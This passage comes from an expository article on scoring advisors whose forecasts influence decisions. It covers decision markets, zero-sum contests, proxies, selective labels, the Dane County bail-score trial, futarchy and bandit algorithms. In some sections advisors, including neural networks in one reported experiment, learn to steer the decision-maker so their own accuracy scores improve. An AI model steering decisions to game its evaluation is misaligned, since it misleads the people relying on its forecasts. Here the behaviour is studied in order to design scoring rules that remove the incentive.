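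All these schemes require the decision-maker to put a value on every outcome, a difficulty that symmetric scores avoid. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that an outcome might change the decision-maker's values or its ability to report them. Chen and colleagues show that such schemes cannot work for some preferences. A hospital with one kidney and two equally sick patients might prefer drawing lots to choosing either patient. No rule of this kind can reliably elicit that preference, because an advisor's expected score from a lottery is never higher than the score from the higher-scoring of its two options.

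Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when there are several advisors, none can be allowed to bet against the project, since anyone who profits from its failure has a reason to give advice that makes it fail. A scheme that works whatever the advisors know must also pay those whose information turns out to be useless. Two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected value must earn the same expected score, even if only one changed the decision. Decision-makers therefore can't reward advisors for changing their minds in the right direction, the way prediction markets do, although they often want to. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting the size of each advisor's share in advance, according to how valuable their information is likely to be.

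### Luck in a share-based record

A scoring rule that gives advisors a good incentive can still be a poor measure of their competence. Under Othman and Sandholm's score, an honest advisor whose patients have a 0.9 chance of recovery averages 0.81, while an equally skilled one whose patients have a 0.5 chance averages 0.25. A decision-maker who compared their scores would give more weight to the advisor with the easier cases.

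Even when the cases are equally hard, an advisor's score under the share scheme depends a lot on luck. An advisor who correctly gives surgery a 0.5 chance of recovery earns either 0.75 or −0.25, purely by chance, depending on whether the patient recovers. The Brier penalty for the same forecast is 0.25 either way.

Suppose another advisor, at a different clinic, gives the same operation a 0.7 chance. Under either score, the overconfident advisor does worse by an average of 0.04 per patient. The accurate advisor has a 95% chance of being ahead after about 68 patients each with the Brier score, and after about 1,250 each with the share scheme.

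If both advise on the same patients, each recovery adds one point to both scores, so the difference between them stays the same. The clinic could also pay advisors in shares but compute their track-record weights from the Brier penalty alone. That works only if advisors care about the payment and not about the weight. An advisor who wants influence would again benefit from steering patients toward the drug.

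### Making advisors compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* removes this kind of luck by giving each advisor their own score minus the average score of the rivals who forecast the same event. These adjusted scores always add up to zero. If the clinic switches to a more predictable treatment, everyone's raw score improves equally, so the adjusted scores stay the same.

The decision rule matters too. In the main version, the decision-maker judges each action by the most favorable forecast that anyone gave it, then takes the action that looks best. The argument for honesty assumes that all advisors know the true probabilities, and it covers two kinds of lie:

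- Suppose somebody overstates a poor treatment and the clinic uses it. A rival can give the true, lower figure without changing the decision, because the clinic looks only at the highest forecast. The rival then beats the liar on accuracy.
- Suppose both advisors understate surgery at 0.2 so that the clinic uses the drug. Their scores are equal, so each gets zero. If one of them switches to 0.5, the clinic operates, and the honest advisor expects to gain 0.09 at the other's expense.

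In every equilibrium, advisors expect a score of zero, because anyone who expected less could do at least as well as the others by changing their report. This rules out any situation in which some advisor could earn a positive score by telling the truth, leaving only those in which everyone reports honestly on the best action and the decision-maker takes it. The paper proves that, among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

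Its motivating example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. The true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A lone forecaster asked for a single number scores best by saying exactly 70%, so the patient doesn't get the extra care. If asked for the risk both with and without extra care, the forecaster scores best by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. A rival who knows the true risks can report 20% with extra care, get the patient treated, and take many points from the dishonest forecaster.

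The assumption of shared knowledge is strong. Suppose the advisors agree that surgery has a 0.5 chance of success, but one mistakenly gives the drug a 0.55 chance, while the other knows its chance is 0.25. The clinic follows the most favorable forecast and uses the drug. The better-informed advisor expects to gain 0.09 from the rival's mistake. They could get the patient the better treatment by claiming that surgery has a 0.56 chance, but would then expect a small loss. The expert in the market for solar and wind energy had the same incentive.

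Averaging the forecasts would make one optimist less influential. But the proof for averaging covers only two advisors, or larger groups that can coordinate. Without coordination, three or more advisors might all understate how well the best action would turn out, and no single advisor could raise the average enough to correct this.

Contests can also make random choice less harmful. A decision-maker who wants honest forecasts for actions other than the best one can choose at random among only the acceptable actions. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that advisors still have an incentive to forecast honestly under some conditions on the decision rule, so a hospital could test three reasonable treatments without using one it considers dangerous.

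In the paper's experiments, networks trained on their own accuracy learned to steer the simulated decision-maker. When each network instead competed against a copy of itself, its forecasts became more accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving after results with the ordinary networks had leveled off. The method also worked when the researcher used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to make the two copies disagree.

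A second experiment started with networks that already steered. Competition between differing copies reduced the steering faster and further than training the networks in a setting where their forecasts had no influence. The paper suggests that competition may have led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions. Changing the scoring formula or the decision rule made no major difference. The results are encouraging, but the environment was small and artificial, and dropout only weakly imitates advisors who know different things.

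As a track record, a contest score measures only relative skill. Two equally skilled advisors average zero against each other, whether they are excellent or bad. Two advisors who agree on the same lie also get zero each, so if both want the decision-maker to take a particular action, the contest gives them no reason to stop lying unless one breaks the agreement.

### Scoring only the forecaster's own error

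Advisors benefit from steering because it reduces the first term of the expected Brier penalty, p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where q is again the forecast and p the true probability. Boeken and colleagues propose estimating the second term, which they call the divergence, and scoring advisors on that alone. An accurate forecast then has an expected penalty of zero whether the event is easy or hard to predict.

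The decision-maker doesn't know p, but it can estimate p from repeated cases. Suppose n patients receive the same treatment after the same forecast q, and a fraction r of them recover. The estimated divergence is

(q − r)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The subtraction is necessary because r differs from p by chance, so even a perfect forecast would otherwise look wrong. If the advisor forecasts 0.5 for surgery and six of ten patients recover, the squared gap is 0.01 and the correction is about 0.027, so the penalty is −0.017. Individual scores can be negative, but the average over many such groups is correct.

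Two patients per treatment are enough to make the incentives right, but too few to measure skill. With two patients and a true chance of 0.5, a perfect forecast gets a penalty of 0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability. An overconfident forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of only 0.04, which the clinic could not detect without many more patients.

Unlike most of the other repairs, this one can work even when the forecast influences the outcome directly. In the election example, the correct forecast of 0.8 has an expected penalty of zero, and the exaggerated forecast of 0.9, which used to score best, has a penalty of 0.0064. But the grader would need several comparable elections that followed the same forecast. The repair also gives all honest forecasts the same score. In the bank example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all have a penalty of zero, so the newspaper has no reason to prefer the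 one that makes the bank most likely to survive.

The advisor at the clinic is also indifferent between lying and honesty, because one who lies about surgery but correctly forecasts the drug's results still expects a penalty of zero. The rule removes the reward for lying but doesn't penalize it, so a small favor from the drug's manufacturer could be enough to make the advisor lie. An advisor who is sincerely pessimistic about surgery would also keep a perfect record.

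Giving each treatment some chance of being chosen would expose both of them, and the clinic wouldn't need to know the exact probabilities. But the incentive to be honest is weaker than with divided scores. If 10% of patients got the treatment with the lower forecast, the lie about surgery would worsen the advisor's score by an average of 0.009 per patient instead of 0.09.

### Grading against a proxy

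A decision can't distort an advisor's score if the score doesn't depend on the decision's outcome. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes a company that must choose between two product lines and has imperfect evidence about one of them. The company keeps the evidence secret and asks advisors to forecast what it shows. It scores the forecasts against the evidence, then uses both the forecasts and the evidence to choose the more promising product. The choice doesn't affect anyone's score, so the company doesn't need to choose at random.

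A company without its own evidence can offer one advisor a share of the profit for revealing their evidence, then use that evidence as the proxy. It could also get the proxy from two advisors by checking their reports against each other. In every version, the pieces of evidence must be independent given the product's true quality, and the people who supply the proxy must not collude with those who forecast it. The company must also know or learn how the proxy relates to success.

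In a simulation with three software agents, each piece of evidence was right two times out of three. After about five million rounds of training, the decisions were as good as those of a statistician who could see all the evidence.

The drawback is that proxies make differences in skill harder to detect. Suppose a product is equally likely to succeed or fail, and the company's secret test is right two times out of three. An advisor who knows the product will succeed can only forecast a 2/3 chance of a good test result, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.222. An advisor who knows nothing forecasts 0.5 and gets 0.25. If the company scored forecasts of success itself, the penalties would be 0 and 0.25. With the proxy, the company would need nearly 90 tests to be 95% confident of ranking an advisor who always knows the outcome above one who never does. Advisors also get no credit for knowledge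 that the test can't reflect, such as how the product will sell in ten years.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) generalizes the idea. Advice should influence the decision, but the grader should use an externalized label, which is a verdict that the advisor's report did not help produce. Without such a label, any of these repairs can fail. For example, an advisor might write a persuasive plan that also sways the person who later judges whether the project succeeded.

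Della Penna gives a sufficient condition for honest advice to survive:

γ > D + 2Lε.

Here γ is how much more an honest advisor expects to earn than a dishonest one, and D is the most an advisor could gain personally from changing the decision. L is how much the verdict can change the payment, and ε is the most the report can shift the probabilities of different verdicts. If γ is 0.09, D is 0.02 and L is 1, then ε must be below 0.035. Doubling every payment doubles γ and L but not D, so larger rewards can outweigh an advisor's interest in the decision but not its influence over the grader.

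### Compensating advisors who have a stake

Boutilier deals with advisors who care about the decision, like the weather forecaster who gets a kickback when the mayor rents the banquet hall. The mayor can give the forecaster an ordinary proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. If the kickback is worth 0.04 points, the mayor deducts 0.04 whenever they rent the hall, which leaves the forecaster with just the proper score. Boutilier proves that every compensation rule that keeps forecasters honest must include such a deduction. The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's decision rule beforehand, as long as they can see the decision afterwards.

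Even a small mistake about the stake can leave much of the incentive to lie in place. If the mayor deducts only 0.03, the forecaster still gains 0.01 from a rental and will lie whenever the true chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.5. Without any deduction, the range was 0.3 to 0.5. Deducting three quarters of the kickback therefore removes only half of that range, because the Brier score penalizes small lies so lightly.

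Boutilier's model assumes that the decision has no effect on the event. At the clinic, compensation could cancel a payment from the drug's manufacturer, but the advisor could still improve an ordinary accuracy score by steering. The clinic would have to combine compensation with one of the other repairs.

### Choosing a repair

The best method depends largely on what the decision-maker wants to learn. If mistakes do little harm and the same decision comes up often, random choice is attractive because it tests advice the decision-maker would otherwise reject. For a rare decision with a measurable result, a share of that result gives the advisor a good reason to recommend the right action, but it takes a long time to show who is skilled. A contest suits advisors with similar information, including copies of one AI model, though copies may also make the same mistakes.

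| Repair | What it gives advisors a reason to report honestly | Main assumptions | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice with divided scores | Forecasts for every action | Exact probabilities are known; advisors care only about average payment | Some bad actions; rare but enormous scores |
| Share of the result | The best action and its expected value | The decision-maker can value every outcome | Scores depend on luck and on how easy the cases are |
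| Share plus accuracy bonus | The best action and all its possible results | The actions' values differ by a known minimum | As for a share; some steering if the gap is smaller than expected |
| Zero-sum contest | The best action and its possible results | Rivals know the same things and don't collude | Scores show only relative skill |
| Estimated divergence | Forecasts for the actions taken | Several comparable outcomes for each action | No reward for recommending a better action; noisy with few cases |
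| Proxy | Evidence that helps to predict the proxy | Independent evidence; no collusion | Differences in skill are hard to see |
| Compensation | Forecasts by advisors with a stake | The stake is known; the decision doesn't affect the event | Lies still pay if the decision-maker misjudges the stake |

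## Estimating how unfollowed advice would have turned out

An advisor with no reason to lie can still be wrong, and the decision-maker needs to find out which advisors are wrong. It has only a record of what each advisor said, what the decision-maker did in response and what happened next. Whether it can learn anything about the rejected advice from that record depends mostly on how it chose which advice to follow.

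### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

Data have selective labels when they include outcomes only for the actions that somebody chose. A court learns whether a defendant would commit a new crime on release only if a judge releases them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out the same problem in hiring, where an employer sees only the performance of the people it hired. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem in 2017, and Kleinberg and colleagues studied it further in 2018 by comparing judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions.

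In an invented example, judges see 1,000 defendants and release most of those without an earlier conviction but few of the others.

| Defendants | Number | Released | Rearrested after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier conviction | 500 | 450 | 45 |
| Earlier conviction | 500 | 150 | 60 |

Two advisors forecast the risk of rearrest after release. An optimist says 10% for defendants without a conviction and 20% for those with one. A pessimist says 25% and 40%. Among the 600 people the judges released, the optimist has the lower average Brier penalty, 0.138 against 0.144. But if the detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same history, the pessimist would have the lower penalty over all 1,000 defendants, 0.176 against 0.185. The optimist was right about the group that judges usually release and badly wrong about the group they usually detain, so most of the optimist's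 mistakes were about detained defendants, whose outcomes could not be observed.

A grader can recover the scores for all 1,000 defendants if three conditions hold:

1. Every action had some chance of being taken in every kind of case. If judges never release people accused of murder, the record cannot show how accurate anyone's forecasts about them are.
2. The record includes every reason for the decision that also bears on the outcome. If judges detain defendants who make threats in court, and nobody writes this down, the detained are more dangerous than their files suggest.
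3. Cases do not affect each other. If releasing one gang member makes another more likely to reoffend, the second person's outcome depends on two decisions.

The first two conditions tend to conflict. Judges who pick out dangerous defendants more carefully release fewer of them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the first condition is rarely reasonable, because cases that people find easy to reject never have an outcome in the data.

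### Making rare outcomes count for more

Inverse probability weighting divides each observed score by the probability of the decision that revealed it. Judges released 90% of the defendants without a conviction, so each of those released counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1 people. They released 30% of the defendants with a conviction, so each of those released counts as about 3.3 people, representing themselves and about 2.3 similar defendants who were detained. The 45 rearrests in the first group become 50, and the 60 in the second become 200. The estimated rearrest rate if judges released everyone is therefore 25%, compared with 17.5% among the people they did release.

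The formula for an advisor's average penalty is

(1/n) Σ Oᵢ · Lᵢ / eᵢ.

Here n is the number of cases, and Oᵢ is 1 if the grader saw the outcome of case i and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is the advisor's penalty in that case, and eᵢ is the probability of the decision that revealed the outcome. The formula gives the correct averages for the two advisors, 0.185 and 0.176. The same division by eᵢ keeps advisors honest when a decision-maker chooses at random, but here it corrects for an unrepresentative sample.

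The drawbacks are also the same. Small probabilities make the results erratic, and the grader needs the correct probabilities, which it must usually estimate from past decisions.

A grader could instead model the outcomes, though the estimates would be only as accurate as the model. Lenders do this when they estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans, a practice that *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls reject inference.

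Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods. The grader first uses a model to predict the outcome of every case, including the unobserved ones. Next, the grader checks the model against the observed outcomes and divides each error by the probability of observing it. The average of these weighted errors then serves as a correction to the model's average prediction:

(1/n) Σ [mᵢ + Oᵢ · (yᵢ − mᵢ) / eᵢ],

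where mᵢ is the model's prediction and yᵢ the actual outcome. To grade an advisor, one replaces the outcome with the advisor's penalty.

Suppose the grader's model predicts a 20% risk for defendants with a conviction, when the true figure is 40%. It predicts 150 rearrests if judges release everyone. Among the 150 released defendants with a conviction, it predicts 30 rearrests, but there were 60. Dividing the 30 rearrests it missed by 0.3, the release rate for defendants with a conviction, adds 100 to the prediction, which gives the right total of 250.

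Now suppose the model is right but the grader mistakenly believes that judges released 60% of each group. Inverse probability weighting alone would give 175 rearrests. The doubly robust estimate is still 250, because the model's errors average out to zero. If the grader makes both mistakes, the doubly robust estimate is wrong, at 200, because the method requires either the model or the release rates to be right.

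Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, applied this approach to problems such as choosing which advertisement to show, where a company sees a user's response only to the advertisement it displayed. They proved that the estimates are accurate if either the outcome model or the model of past decisions is good. In their experiments, the estimates also varied less than those from existing methods. But both models rely on recorded information, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) stresses that a grader can't adjust for something that influenced the decision-maker but isn't in the data.

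### Leaving the flood barrier open one time in ten

Random choice guarantees the first two conditions, because the decision-maker knows each action's probability and no hidden reason can affect the draw. Suppose the AI leaves the flood barrier open in a randomly chosen tenth of storms. Over 100 storms, about ten will test A's and B's conflicting estimates of how likely a flood is when the barrier is open.

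A gives a probability of 0.8 and B gives 0.1. If A is right, A's expected Brier penalty in those storms is 0.16 and B's is 0.65. After ten tests, the gap of 0.49 has a standard error of about 0.18, and A will be ahead about 99% of the time. If B is right, the expected gap is also 0.49, but in B's favor.

Inverse probability weighting is simple here because every test has the same weight, but the grader should divide by the number of tests that took place. Counting each test as ten storms and dividing by 100 instead raises the standard error to 0.23, because the number of tests also varies by chance.

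If A is right, the tests cause about seven extra floods. If the AI is only deciding about this barrier, the tests may not be worth even a small risk, since closing the barrier is at least as safe whichever advisor is right. The tests make more sense if closing the barrier is expensive, for instance because it stops ships from reaching the port, or if the AI will rely on the same advisors for many other decisions. The AI may also need fewer than ten tests, since as few as three storms with the barrier open can give strong evidence for one advisor or the other.

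### When nobody should run the test

A city would not let an AI flood it to test which advisor is right. Random tests are also hard to justify when the harm is permanent, when the people at risk have not consented, or when there is already good evidence that one action is worse. A decision-maker can sometimes learn from safer cases instead.

The AI could leave the barrier open only in storms that threaten empty fields. That limits the damage, but the result helps to grade A and B only if they disagree about how the barrier works, not about how large storms differ from small ones. A port with several barriers could also run a pilot, leaving the least important one open while still closing the others.

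Cases near the decision threshold also provide evidence. Suppose the AI closes the barrier whenever the expected surge is above two meters. Storms with expected surges of 1.99 and 2.01 meters are nearly identical, but the barrier is open in one and closed in the other, so comparing many such pairs works almost like a randomized experiment. We can learn little from this comparison about four-meter surges, which the city most needs to understand.

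Courts often assign cases to judges at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of 100 similar ones. A grader can ask an advisor which 20 of the lenient judge's 90 should also have been detained. The outcomes of the remaining 70 are known because the lenient judge released them all. If 8 of them were rearrested, compared with 11 of the strict judge's 70, the advisor chose better than the strict judge. Lakkaraju and colleagues' 2017 method works this way. It relies on defendants about whom judges disagree, so it can't evaluate advice to release someone every judge would detain.

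For some decisions, there is no acceptable experiment and no useful disagreement. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient in a coma, nobody will learn whether that patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses real outcomes where they exist and, for patients like this one, experts' guesses about recovery. These guesses may be the best evidence available, but scoring advisors against them rewards agreement with the experts. If the experts are too pessimistic about some injury, an advisor who predicts recovery more accurately will lose points.

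### Trials that randomize the advice

A researcher can randomize whether the decision-maker sees the advice, rather than randomizing the action itself. The decision-maker still chooses the action freely, so nobody has to take one they think is wrong. This makes trials possible in settings such as courts, where the law may require a human to decide.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was the first real-world randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond (a promise to return) or require cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the person's risk of missing a court date, committing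 a new crime, or committing a violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

Court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, and prosecutors could not manipulate them. The researchers enrolled cases from mid-2017 through 2019 and planned to follow each for two years. The published analyses use interim data on 1,891 people, about 40% of the enrolled cases.

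The judge issued 705 signature bonds in each group, which was 74.8% of the cases without the scores and 74.4% of the cases with them. The scores did have some influence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had, but that seeing it did not significantly reduce the judge's errors.

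Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the trial can measure how the advice changed the rate of those errors, even though nobody knows which people with cash bail would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Randomization makes the two groups alike on average, so each should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Each of these people either gets a signature bond, which is the right decision, or gets cash bail needlessly. If advice raises the share who correctly get a signature bond by one percentage point, it must lower the share who needlessly get cash bail by one point.

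The counts from Imai and colleagues illustrate the calculation for new crimes:

| | Without the scores | With the scores |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |

With the scores, the share of correct signature bonds was 0.7 percentage points higher, so the share of needless bail decisions should be 0.7 points lower. The share of signature bonds followed by a new crime was also 1.1 points lower. Together these suggest 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases, but the standard error is about 3.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

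The interim data could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit, although Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise. The recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by only 5.6 points. Even if that whole increase had come from corrected mistakes, the improvement would have been only one and a half times the standard error in this simple calculation. Trials of advice generally need many cases, because researchers can learn about its effect only from the decisions it changes.

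### What such a trial can say about advice nobody followed

The formula did not make the decisions for any group in the trial, but its recommendation is known in every case, so researchers can compare it with the judge's decision. Among people whose judge did not see the scores, the formula's recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision in 195 cases and more lenient in 89.

In 195 cases, the formula recommended cash bail but the judge issued a signature bond, so the outcome shows which was right. The judge demanded bail in another 89 cases where the formula recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how those people would have done on a signature bond, so the researchers calculate the best and worst possible results. The range is fairly narrow because these cases are less than a tenth of the total.

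Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the formula alone would have imposed needless bail substantially more often than the judge did. Which is better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. For new crimes, they find that the judge is clearly better if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a crime. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. The formula was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

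The same method can grade an advisor that had no part in the trial. The researchers asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to recommend a decision in each case. They found that it too would have imposed needless bail much more often than the judge. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable, but anyone could test them on the same records without affecting any defendant.

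A trial of this kind measures benefit, as the radiotherapy researchers recommended, but only for one decision-maker. The advisor looks useless if the judge ignores excellent advice or would have made the same decisions without it.

The Dane County trial also depends on the scores affecting people only through the judge's decision in their own case. A judge who sees the scores in half the cases may learn how the formula works and apply its logic to the other half, which would make the advice look less useful than it is. Ben-Michael and colleagues try to limit this problem by studying only each person's first arrest in the period, but the judge could still learn from other people's cases.

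Finally, the analysis scores each decision by what would have happened on a signature bond, so bail counts as correct for anyone who would then have committed a crime, even if bail would not have prevented it. Imai and colleagues distinguish preventable crimes from those that would happen either way, but telling them apart requires stronger assumptions.

### Grading a forecast for one particular treatment

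Medical forecasts often take the form "if this patient gets no transplant, the risk of death is 50%." Many patients then get one, so no one observes what would have happened to them without it. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) cites a review of 13 studies that made such forecasts. None of the studies had assessed their forecasts' accuracy.

Grading the forecast only on patients who never had a transplant biases the score. Doctors may give transplants to the sickest patients first, so the remaining patients are not typical. Also, someone who dies in the first week on the waiting list has had little chance to get a transplant, so the group that never gets one contains too many early deaths.

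Keogh and van Geloven instead follow each untreated patient until they receive a transplant and then remove them from the analysis, which is called artificial censoring. Patients who are still waiting get extra weight to make up for similar patients who have been removed. If four out of five people with a certain set of test results have had transplants by some date, the fifth counts as five people. The grader updates the weights as patients' health changes, because those changes affect who gets the next organ. A weighted Brier score then estimates how accurate the forecasts would have been if nobody had received a transplant.

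In Keogh and van Geloven's simulations, a correct model for untreated patients scored worse under the shortcut than giving everyone the average risk. The weighted method gave the right score, but it needs conditions much like those for the bail example. When the researchers deliberately broke one of these conditions, the weighted method's estimates became biased, though they were still less biased than the shortcut's in 58 of 64 comparisons.

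They then applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver. The average forecast risk of dying or becoming too ill for a transplant within three years was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The researchers also compared pairs of patients to see how often the one who had the bad outcome first also had the higher forecast risk. The forecasts for life without a transplant were right 75% of the time, but those for life with one were right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

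An advisor can therefore be good at predicting the results of one action and barely better than chance at predicting those of another. A decision-maker who gives each advisor a single track-record weight would miss this. The difference matters for liver transplants because the hospital wants to know how much each patient would gain from one, which depends on the forecasts both with and without it.

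### When the reasons are not on record

Decision-makers often know things that aren't in the data. The judge in Dane County read a police officer's account of each arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family. The researchers had none of this information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that in such cases the data generally narrow the answer to a range, and a single figure requires further assumptions.

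Assuming nothing about the missing outcomes gives the widest range. In the invented bail example, 105 of the 600 people the judges released were rearrested. Anywhere from none to all of the 400 they detained might have been rearrested if released, so the rearrest rate if all 1,000 had been released is between 10.5% and 50.5%. Within that range, either advisor could have the lower Brier penalty, the optimist by up to 0.049 or the pessimist by up to 0.106.

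Suppose the grader makes the modest assumption that judges mostly had good reasons for their decisions, so detained defendants were at least as risky as released ones with the same history, but no more than one and a half times as risky. The rearrest rate is then between 25% and 32%, and the pessimist's penalty is better by 0.009 to 0.038. The grader still doesn't know either advisor's exact score but does know that the pessimist should get more weight.

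The assumption has to come from outside the data, so the grader should check how far it can be relaxed before the ranking changes. A ranking that would reverse if detained people were slightly safer than released people is weak evidence for giving one advisor more weight.

Ignoring the missing cases can be much worse than accepting a range of estimates. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a simple example, restated here in terms of loans. All applicants would repay, but the lender's model can raise its repayment forecast for one of two groups only by lowering it for the other. The lender accepts only the group with the higher forecast, which is a tenth of the applicants. They all repay, so retraining raises their forecast further and lowers the forecast for the other nine tenths. The lender keeps rejecting those applicants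 and never learns that they would have repaid. The same training on everyone's outcomes would have given both groups a forecast of 50%.

They fix this by using real outcomes for accepted applicants and a pessimistic estimate of the model's error for rejected ones, based on a range for those applicants' chance of repaying. They prove that each round of retraining then stays within a limited distance of the result with complete data. The limit is smaller if the lender rejects fewer people or can narrow the range. In simulated lending, the method's results were close to those of training on everyone's outcomes. A grader could similarly assume a range of possible outcomes for rejected advice instead of leaving that advice out of the advisor's record.

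### Whether conditional market prices show what an action would cause

A recent dispute about prediction markets also centers on hidden reasons. Robin Hanson proposed running one market per action and cancelling the bets on actions not taken. This became the basis for futarchy, a form of government in which such markets choose policies. In June 2025, Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the prices do not show what each action would cause.

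The post describes two markets on Tesla's share price, one if the board fires Elon Musk as chief executive and one if it keeps him. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but have heard that the chair of the board may hate Musk enough to damage the company. If the board fires him, the rumor is probably true, and Tesla is in trouble for other reasons. The price in the "fired" market could therefore be lower even though firing him would help. The operator who closes the flood barrier after seeing the water creates the same problem, because closing it is then a sign of danger.

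Dynomight argues that promising to do whatever the market recommends doesn't solve this, using an example with two coins. An ordinary coin lands heads 60% of the time. A trick coin has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, and the organizer flips whichever coin has the more expensive contract and refunds bets on the other. If traders expect to learn the truth about the trick coin before the market closes, its contract is worth almost a dollar. They will win if the coin always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, the organizer will flip the ordinary coin and refund them.

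A user of Manifold, a prediction-market site, tried this, and the price for the trick coin rose to about 90%. Dynomight had predicted this result, but it does not show that the market makes a bad decision, because the traders know which coin is better by closing time.

In a second, more troubling version of the game, each day there is a one in 30 chance that the market closes immediately and a one in 30 chance that the organizer reveals the truth about the trick coin. A trader who buys the trick coin's contract before the reveal can expect to break even at about 74 cents, so the market may close early and select that coin over the better one. Here, that lowers the chance of winning by only one percentage point. But if the trick coin had just a 45% chance of being the winning kind, its contract would still be worth about 62 cents, and a market that closed early would select it over a coin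 that wins 60% of the time.

Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can fix this as long as the organizer refunds cancelled bets. Two traders might agree about everything that happens when the bets stand and disagree only about what would happen otherwise. Any payout formula gives them the same expected profit, so both will make the same bids.

Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that both coin games produce biased prices but attributes the bias to information that comes out after traders set a price and then affects the decision. Hanson recommends letting people with inside information trade and announcing a decision just before making it. If the right time to decide is uncertain, the organizer can run a new market at each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options.

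Others disagree about how serious the problem is. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made a similar objection in 2015, and *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* says this problem alone is enough to cripple futarchy. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from Manifold's newsletter, compares it to gerrymandering, a real abuse that doesn't make democracy unworkable. The newsletter also reports that traders used conditional markets to beat one opponent at rock paper scissors by four rounds to three, but random play would also have produced a winner.

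Dynomight is right that a conditional price is not generally an estimate of what an action would cause, but Hanson is right that it becomes one if the traders know everything that can affect the decision. Hanson's requirement is close to the condition that a grader's records include every reason for a decision. An AI that publishes its decision rule and all its inputs may realistically meet this requirement. But a company's board or a president will usually know things that traders do not, and may have good reasons to keep them secret.

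Random choice would solve the problem for them as well. Hanson suggests in *Decision Selection Bias* that a decision-maker could commit to rolling two dice and, on a double one, letting a coin toss decide whether to change policy. Prices for bets that count only when the coin is tossed would show what each policy causes, since no hidden reason can influence the coin. The decision-maker would act against its judgment only once in 72 decisions on average. But the organizer would cancel the bets 35 times out of 36, so traders would have little reason to research them carefully unless the stakes were very large.

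## Updating weights round after round

When an AI takes advice every day, today's weights determine whose advice it follows, and the results of following that advice determine tomorrow's weights. This loop can shut out a good advisor even if everyone is honest. It causes more problems if the world reacts to the AI's choices, or if advisors plan ahead to keep their weight.

### How a good advisor gets locked out

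Suppose two advisors always recommend different actions. One's advice succeeds 70% of the time and the other's 60%. The AI tries each once and from then on follows whichever has the higher average success rate. With probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the better advisor fails on the first try and the other succeeds. The better advisor's average is then 0 and the other's can never fall that low, so the AI never follows the better advisor again. It loses about ten successes in every 100 decisions as a result.

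If both advisors fail at first and the AI picks between them at random until one succeeds, the AI then sticks with that advisor forever. Such ties raise the chance of ending up with the worse advisor to at least 0.23. Even after a longer trial of ten tries each, there is a 15% chance that the better advisor's average is 0.5 or lower. The other's average will settle near 0.6, so the AI may well never return to the better one.

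This happens because the AI corrects only one kind of mistake. If it overrates an advisor, it follows the advice and discovers the error. If it underrates one, it stops following the advice and gets no more evidence about that advisor.

Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, describe an investor who follows one of several financial experts each day. If the investor sees every expert's advice, they can work out what each expert would have earned them, which is called full feedback. If they buy advice from only one expert a day, they learn only how that advice did. This is called bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. An AI that chooses between real actions usually gets bandit feedback even if it hears all the advice, because it sees the result of only the action it takes.

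### Exploring with EXP4

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, prevent lock-in with an algorithm called EXP4, which combines multiplicative weights with random exploration. Each round has four steps:

1. Every advisor gives a probability to each of the K available actions. A firm recommendation is a probability of 1.
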